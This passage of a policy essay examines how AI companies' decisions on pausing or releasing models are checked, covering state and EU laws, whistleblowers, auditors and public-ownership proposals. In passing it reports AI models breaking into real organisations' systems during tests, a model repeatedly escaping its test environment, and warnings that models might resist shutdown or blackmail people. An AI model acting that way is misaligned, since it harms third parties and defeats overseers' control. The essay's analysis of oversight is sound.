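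Anthropic's pauses also followed accidents during testing. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. A month later it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic made these decisions itself, and most of what the public knows about them comes from the company. The pauses apparently did little damage to its business. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by 45 percent to $16.8 billion in the three months to September, and blames the slower growth on weaker models and other problems, not on the pauses.

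Anthropic's thresholds did not clearly require it to pause. They cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking in general, which an earlier version of the policy had listed as a subject for investigation. The company paused voluntarily, after the damage had occurred.

### The argument that no company can slow down alone

Anthropic's argument about competition depends on how much of its work would move to less careful rivals if it paused. Suppose four developers each do 25 units of work a year. Each unit adds 1 to the total risk at the careful developer and 1.5 at the others, so the total is 137.5. If the careful developer pauses and its rivals take over all its work, the risk rises to 150. If they take over only half, it falls to about 131. Pausing increases the total risk only if more than two-thirds of the work moves, and that threshold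 is lower when the rivals are more careless.

Little work can move to rivals during a two-week pause, because they would need more computers and staff to take it on. Over a two-year pause, a company's customers, investors and employees might all leave. The argument that work will move to rivals is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against the pauses OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026. Some of the danger also comes from a company's own experiments. When OpenAI stops training a model that keeps escaping its test environment, that model poses less danger even if Google trains another one.

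The arithmetic leaves out an important part of Anthropic's case, which is that a leading company might use its influence to spread a safety technique to every developer or persuade a government to act. But a company that expects to use its lead well also profits from keeping it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic warns in its stock market filing that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can increasingly improve itself. Such self-improvement is close to the capability at which Anthropic's safety policy might require a delay.

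Sam Altman agreed with Dario Amodei's call for a joint slowdown, but Anthropic's filing does not commit the company to slowing down alone, according to Mowshowitz. Williams and Freund reply that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone. Competition law also limits what the companies can agree among themselves.

### California's law

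California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish information about each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

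SB 53 therefore turns a company's own promises into legal duties, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic, for example, publishes a separate framework to comply with the law. Breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate SB 53, although the law also prohibits some misleading statements about risk. The penalty is also small, at most $1 million for one violation, whereas the delay in the earlier example of a diagnostic model would have cost OpenAI $500 million.

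In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that SB 1047 would have required yearly independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10 percent of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30 percent after that, or $100 million and then $300 million for a model that used $1 billion of computing. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), critics say legislators also weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them.

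Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack frightened the industry and led OpenAI to stop training for two weeks, but it was too small to fall under a law meant to warn officials about such dangers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the outcome a mistake.

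No penalty under SB 53 has become public so far. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI cites older laws on its title page, but it could have a larger effect than an SB 53 penalty if the court orders the changes he wants.

Defenders of SB 53 see it mainly as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that legislators risk adopting rules that do not work if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions and gives officials information to check those precautions. But the report concludes that California needs better evaluators and must make sure it hears about serious incidents.

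### Voluntary auditors

Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment in September 2026. SB 813 lets approved independent verification organisations assess AI models from 1 January 2027, according to the California State Senate. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes these organisations as super-auditors that can judge whether a developer does more than the legal minimum. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it, even though participation is voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence and transparency, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

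A developer that expects a bad assessment can decline to have one. Assessments might still put pressure on companies if customers or insurers began to demand good results. Assessors could find it hard to stay independent in such a small field. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at the California office that receives the incident reports.

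### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill than California's SB 53. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 and signed it in December 2025 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). The two laws now cover largely the same companies and impose similar duties, though New York allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The New York law exempts universities engaged in research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

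Illinois's SB 315 also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains. The federal government may try to overturn all three states' laws. President Trump has issued an executive order opposing state regulation of AI, but KPMG considers it unclear whether his administration will use the order against these laws.

The European Union has more power over a release. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and access to the model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce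 the risk, restrict the model's sale or withdraw the model from the European market.

| Law | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | No |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessment | None for declining | January 2027 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | None required | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | No |
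| EU AI Act | Commission can evaluate the model | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | Yes, within the EU |

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026 at about $35 billion. On that basis the Commission could fine the company about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. But the Commission has had this power only since August, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use it.

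The Commission does not approve models in advance, and its power to withdraw one from the market would have done little about the incidents of 2026. The main model involved in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to sell. A developer can also keep a dangerous model out of Europe while continuing to train it in California. EU rules do require some precautions before release. Under the code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, a developer must judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before continuing development. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a growing international consensus on published safety frameworks, but governments still disagree about who should be able to overrule a developer's judgment.

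### How outsiders find out

Officials cannot question a company's decision to continue risky training if they don't know about it. Employees are often the best source, because they can see when a company's practice differs from its published policy. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports, and bans retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Late amendments narrowed the protection against retaliation to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). An engineer who happens to discover a hidden test result might not be protected. California's general whistleblower law protects more employees, but only if they have reason to believe someone broke a law, and releasing a dangerous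 model may be legal.

Anthropic's own policy is broader in some ways. Any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. It gives most staff the full version of its risk reports, so they can compare it with the public version. But an employee who suffered retaliation might find the company's promise difficult to enforce in court.

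Embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with access to its models and internal records, would give outsiders a more regular view. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI shows what this access might achieve. They found weaknesses that nobody could have discovered by using ChatGPT, but they relied on OpenAI to fix them and could not confirm that it had. Evaluators would be more useful if they could return to check the fixes and publish their conclusions without the company's permission.

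The White House also favours outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A day later an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The agency can sue a company for deceiving consumers about its safeguards, but a company that openly takes a large risk has not necessarily deceived anyone. The agency also normally keeps the documents it collects confidential unless it brings a case.

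Companies that sell shares to the public must also tell investors about important risks. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that models might resist shutdown or blackmail people, and that new ones may arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate. Mowshowitz still thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. A filing can disclose many risks and still play down the danger, because a long list can satisfy the law without showing which risks worry the company most.

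If Anthropic falsely told investors that it had a safeguard, shareholders could sue over a fall in the share price, and the Securities and Exchange Commission could seek penalties. The shareholders' lawyers might then obtain internal records that no customer could demand. But shareholders would be compensated only for their own losses, and if the company accurately warned them that a model was dangerous, the warning would not give them the right to stop its release.

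## Proposals for giving the public a say

People affected by a company's decisions about a technology usually have no say in those decisions. Reformers would change this by letting more people sue, putting different people on boards, imposing duties on companies that drop a product, paying companies for the public value they create, or making the public a shareholder.

Device A from the earlier example shows what such proposals need to supply. It earns its owner 5 a year and is worth 60 to its users. Suppose the owner drops it for device B, which would earn 15 a year less if another company kept A on sale. The owner would then refuse any offer below 15 a year. Nobody could pay more than 60, even if A cost nothing to run and users paid all it was worth to them. A deal is possible between those limits, but a commercial operator that expects to earn 5 a year can't pay 15. Someone else has to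 contribute at least 10 a year, and has to know that A may be withdrawn. If the owner still refuses, only compulsion can keep A on sale.

### Wider rights to sue

In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of her report on AI companies, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken the incentive to put mission above profit. But she thinks listings also create new opportunities for shareholder activism, and she includes the stricter duties that securities law places on listed companies among the tools civil society can use.

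Activist shareholders typically propose resolutions for a company's annual meeting, but most resolutions are only advisory. Anthropic's founders could defeat any resolution with their 50.1 percent of the votes, though heavy support among the other shareholders might embarrass them. Securities law also involves officials who have no authority over a company's mission. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public. These measures mainly protect investors, so they would affect a decision to drop device A only if the owner had misled the market about it.

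A more direct reform would let someone other than a large shareholder enforce the purpose of a public benefit corporation (PBC). The model law behind many states' benefit corporation statutes already lets a company name other people who may sue. An implant maker could give its patients that right, but it has little reason to do so. In Britain, a public official regulates community interest companies, a legal form for social enterprises. The regulator can investigate a company, sue in its name and, in serious cases, remove its directors.

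Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, would require American companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to obtain a federal charter and consider everyone their business affects. State attorneys general could ask a federal office to revoke the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law. Revoking a charter is too drastic for most decisions about a product, because closing the company would hurt the people who depend on it. A British-style regulator could instead ask a court to make the board consider offers for device A.

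The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, opposes new private rights to sue over AI. It says such rights have led to abusive lawsuits and that injured people already have robust ways to seek a remedy. The second claim is hard to accept for injuries caused by delay, given that the Gilead patients lost. Legislators could reduce the risk of abuse by letting beneficiaries seek court orders but not damages, or by allowing only a public officer to sue. An officer would be less likely to bring a weak case for money, but might ignore a good one that affected only 350 people.

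### Public directors, worker directors and citizens' panels

Lawsuits usually begin after a company has made its decision. In *Where the Law Ends* (1975), the law professor Christopher Stone proposed that the largest companies have public directors on their boards, nominated by a federal commission. He wanted additional public directors where a company kept breaking the law or an industry posed a known danger. Public directors would hear about plans early and could raise harms that managers preferred not to discuss.

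Other directors could outvote public directors, and a parent company might ignore them. Fortune counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, and calls one a spectacular failure. Its article discusses a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter on what they call "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the social mission. In 2021 that board wanted to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company the next year, and the board sued but failed to get an order blocking the sale. Public directors may still be worth having when they lose, because the minutes record their objections for a regulator or court to find later.

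Worker directors have a longer record. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the managers. The shareholders' side normally chooses the chair, who can break a tie. Many smaller companies give workers a third of the seats. Opponents of this system, called co-determination, feared owners would invest less if workers could claim part of the return.

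Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining tested that fear in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). In August 1994 Germany stopped requiring worker directors in new stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees, but kept the requirement for existing ones. Jäger and colleagues compared companies founded before and after the change. Those with worker directors had more capital, and there was no clear effect on profits. Workers did not receive a larger share of profits in their wages.

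These results suggest that giving workers a third of the seats does little harm to a company, but they don't show that it helps anyone outside. Workers held half the seats on the supervisory boards of BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen when the three companies agreed to limit their exhaust-cleaning technology. The worker directors may not have known about the agreement, but the workers who elected them also depended on car sales for their jobs. Warren's bill would let employees elect at least 40 percent of a large company's directors. At an AI company, many employees own shares, so their representatives might favour an early release as much as investors do.

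Citizens' panels would bring in people with no such stake. In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), the researcher Aviv Ovadya proposed that social media companies refer contentious policies to assemblies of ordinary people chosen by lottery. The company would pay members for their time and provide experts for them to question. A commission that OpenAI set up to advise it on its nonprofit also wanted control to extend beyond the company. Newsday reported that the commission's convener, Daniel Zingale, said AI was "too important to entrust to any one sector", including the government.

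A panel needs a narrower job than deciding what benefits humanity. It could hear from the owner, users and possible new operators of device A, then recommend whether the owner should accept an offer. The owner's board would have to publish a reply by a fixed date.

People without training may misjudge technical evidence, although Ireland's experience suggests that they can handle a difficult subject. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. The government then held a referendum, and about 66 percent of voters agreed. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention without a filter, but his government weakened or dropped many of them. A company would find it even easier to ignore a panel, especially if it also chose the panel's question.

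### Duties to people with implants

Medical researchers and ethicists have developed the most detailed ideas about what a company owes people who depend on its product. Much of their work concerns implants that stimulate the brain or read its signals. *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* explains that after a trial ends, the manufacturer may stop making compatible parts or go out of business, and insurers can refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is still experimental. If the battery then dies, a severe illness that resisted other treatments can return.

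Joseph Fins, a medical ethicist, proposed a principle of non-abandonment for trials of implanted devices. *The ethics of explantation* quotes his view that anyone who runs or sponsors a trial becomes responsible for the participants' continuing care and its cost once they have the implant. A group led by the neurologist Michael Okun searched for work on device abandonment and found only 7 relevant articles among 734. It then brought together the interested parties to agree on a definition, according to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. Under that definition, a company or research team abandons patients if it neglects the basics of consent, fails to give reasonable support until the end of the device's labelled lifetime, or leaves an immediate safety problem unresolved. Whether a failed trial counts as abandonment depends on the circumstances.

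These principles aren't yet general law. *Consent in flux* describes Lázaro-Muñoz and colleagues' study of 23 researchers and 21 patients, which found no clear standard for whether people should keep an experimental implant when a trial ends. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* supports advance discussion of technical support, removal and the cost of moving to another treatment, but finds no universal legal rule.

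Legislators could build such a rule from provisions already used elsewhere. A company that planned to drop an implant would have to give six months' notice, publish its reasons and support existing users for the labelled lifetime. Anyone could offer to take over the product during a fixed period, as they can when an American railway plans to abandon a line. The company would deposit its designs and software with an independent custodian. Business customers already use such deposits, known as escrow, to get a program's source code if its supplier goes bankrupt. For an implant, the deposit would also need to include test data, manufacturing instructions and any passwords needed to unlock the device.

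Hospitals often have no other supplier, so they may struggle to demand these terms in their contracts. Some of the doctors in *How physician relationships with neurotechnology companies impact clinical practice* felt that they had less bargaining power than the companies, which also control much of the information about new devices. This imbalance is a good argument for putting the duties in law.

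Patients tend to think companies should provide the support. In *Ethical implications of neurotechnology in industry-academia partnerships*, 13 of the 16 people interviewed wanted companies to maintain their devices, though such a small group may not be typical. Developers are divided. One, in *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, saw the end of an early trial as a grey area, because researchers repeatedly tell participants that they may not benefit. But participants who accept that risk have not obviously agreed to give up a device that turns out to help them. Another developer recalled the shock and loss of a paralysed participant who had to give up a device after long training.

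The duties would be expensive, and a bankrupt company might be unable to meet them. A government could require companies to set money aside before the first sale, as American coal mining companies must post bonds to guarantee that they restore the land. If parts and technical help cost $2,000 a year for each user, ten years of support would cost $20,000, or about 13 percent of the $150,000 price of an Argus II. For 350 users, the company would have to set aside $7 million. Second Sight was already losing money at that price, so the requirement might have kept the device off the market. A public fund could cover part of the cost for devices that treat rare conditions.

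### Buying patents and promising to pay

Public money can also influence a company earlier, while it is still deciding what to develop. In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments buy valuable patents and let everyone use the inventions. To set the price, a government would hold an auction and offer the owner a fixed multiple of the winning bid, because inventions are usually worth more to society than to their owners. The owner could refuse. In a few randomly selected cases, the highest bidder would have to buy the patent, which would give bidders a reason to bid honestly. France made a simpler purchase in 1839, when it paid pensions for the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, and published the method.

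An owner could persuade friendly companies to overbid, although the random sales would make that risky for them. A fixed multiple of the bid can also be too low. If bidders expected to earn 5 a year from device A and bid that amount, doubling the bid would give 10, and the owner would refuse because it stands to lose 15. The government would have to pay at least three times the bid. It would also need the manufacturing know-how.

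In an advance market commitment, donors promise to buy a product if it meets set standards, before any company has agreed to supply it. Five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Under the scheme, which began in 2009, a manufacturer had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received up to another $3.50 a dose until it had used up its share of the fund.

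GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in 2010. Each promised 30 million doses a year, 15 percent of the 200 million target, and so qualified for 15 percent of the money, or $225 million. At $3.50 a dose, that amount covers about 64 million of the 300 million doses each company promised over ten years.

Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). More than 150 million children had received a vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries had caught up with worldwide coverage about five years faster than they did for the vaccine against rotavirus (a cause of severe diarrhoea), which had no such commitment. This comparison suggests the money helped, but the two vaccines also differed in other ways.

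Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, objected that GSK and Pfizer had already developed their vaccines for rich countries and received too much for supplying poor ones. The commitment is therefore weak evidence that such promises lead to new inventions. Its defenders can reply that poor countries often waited more than a decade for a new vaccine, and that manufacturers had to build more capacity to serve them. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India became available at $2 a dose only in 2020, as the scheme was ending.

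The cost of supporting device A depends heavily on who receives the money. Paying the owner to keep A would cost at least 35 a year, because the owner would earn 5 from A instead of the 40 it could earn from B. Helping another operator buy A would cost at least 10.

### Public shares in AI companies

Several American politicians and executives now want the public to own part of the AI companies. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, Wu (2026) asks which kinds of ownership would redistribute AI's gains and which would strengthen public oversight. The main proposals differ greatly on this point.

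Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious proposal in June 2026. The summary of his *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with at least $200 million a year in AI-related revenue. *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis by the free-market think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, halving everyone else's stake. Seven commissioners, no more than four from any one party, would manage the shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress.

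The commission would vote the shares and place representatives on company boards. These directors would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and the commission's other goals even if this hurt the company financially, and shareholders could not hold them liable for it. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, quotes him as saying that the public must be able to slow AI down. Unlike a citizen who sues, the commission could act before a company releases a model.

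Sanders values the fund at about $7 trillion and wants it to pay out 5 percent a year, which is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. But Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) notes that the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders said the money would come from the companies' dividends. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to the stock market filing Lévesque cites, so it would have little to distribute.

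Altman's reported proposal is much smaller. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, he suggested that OpenAI and its main competitors each give the government 5 percent. OpenAI's 5 percent would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking. If that stake paid out 5 percent of its value each year, each American would get about $10. Sanders told AP (*Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026) that people like Altman and Trump might be hoping to "buy off the public" with a small share of the profits. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, defends limited stakes without votes, partly on the grounds that companies that use public computing power or contracts should return some of the gains. Without votes, the public would receive income but have no say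 over a model's release.

Trump has said he "might" take government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His administration already has stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Cato's Tad DeHaven told CBS that a referee should not have a personal stake in the teams. A government that owned half of OpenAI would lose about half the profit from any release its regulators stopped, and might be tempted to favour OpenAI over a newcomer. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wrote that nobody would trust an American company partly owned by its government, according to Buntz (2026), *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*.

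Sanders's bill partly addresses DeHaven's concern by giving the shares to a commission with strict rules on conflicts of interest. It also bars the commission from coordinating how the companies compete, though the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the representatives have the same goals. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the commissioners would be appointed by politicians whom voters could replace. A golden share with a veto but no claim to profits would remove the financial temptation, though its use could be just as political, as at U.S. Steel.

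In an interview for Mother Jones' *What AI regulation and ownership could be* (2026), B Cavello of the Aspen Institute preferred publicly accessible, open-source AI to part-ownership of the large companies. If people could run and adapt such systems themselves, they would lose less when a company withdrew its own system. But open systems would do little to restrain a company building something dangerous, and might give others the means to build it too.

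### Saving device A

Most of these proposals provide only part of what is needed to rescue device A, and its owner could get around each of them.

| Proposal | Knowledge | Money | Compulsion | How the owner could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider rights to sue | Company records, once a case is under way | None | Court order | Record a brief discussion of users' interests, or give up PBC status first |
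| Public or worker directors | Early, but confidential | None | Only with enough votes | Let managers decide without the board |
| Citizens' panel | Public hearing | None | Duty to reply | Ask the panel after the engineers have left |
| Abandonment duties | Public notice | Support fund for existing users | Duty to consider offers | Label the device with a short lifetime, or cut support without announcing an end |
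| Patent buyout or purchase commitment | None | Public or charitable funds | None | Sell the patent but keep the know-how |
| Public shares with votes, if A is an AI system | Through board members | Possibly dividends | Votes on the board and at shareholder meetings | Sell to foreign owners and move management abroad |

A combination would work better. Suppose the law requires notice, and a new operator offers 20 a year for device A, with 5 from its expected earnings and 15 from a charity. The owner would be 5 better off accepting than shelving the device, because it would lose only 15 on B. It might still hold out for 50, knowing the users have no alternative.

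A regulator could order a sale at a price that covers the owner's loss, but the loss of 15 is a forecast, and the owner has an incentive to exaggerate it. Nobody has yet sold device B, so the regulator can't check the forecast against accounts, as it could with a railway line. The medical charities' form of arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal unchanged, could help, because an owner that demanded 50 would probably lose to a bidder that offered 20.
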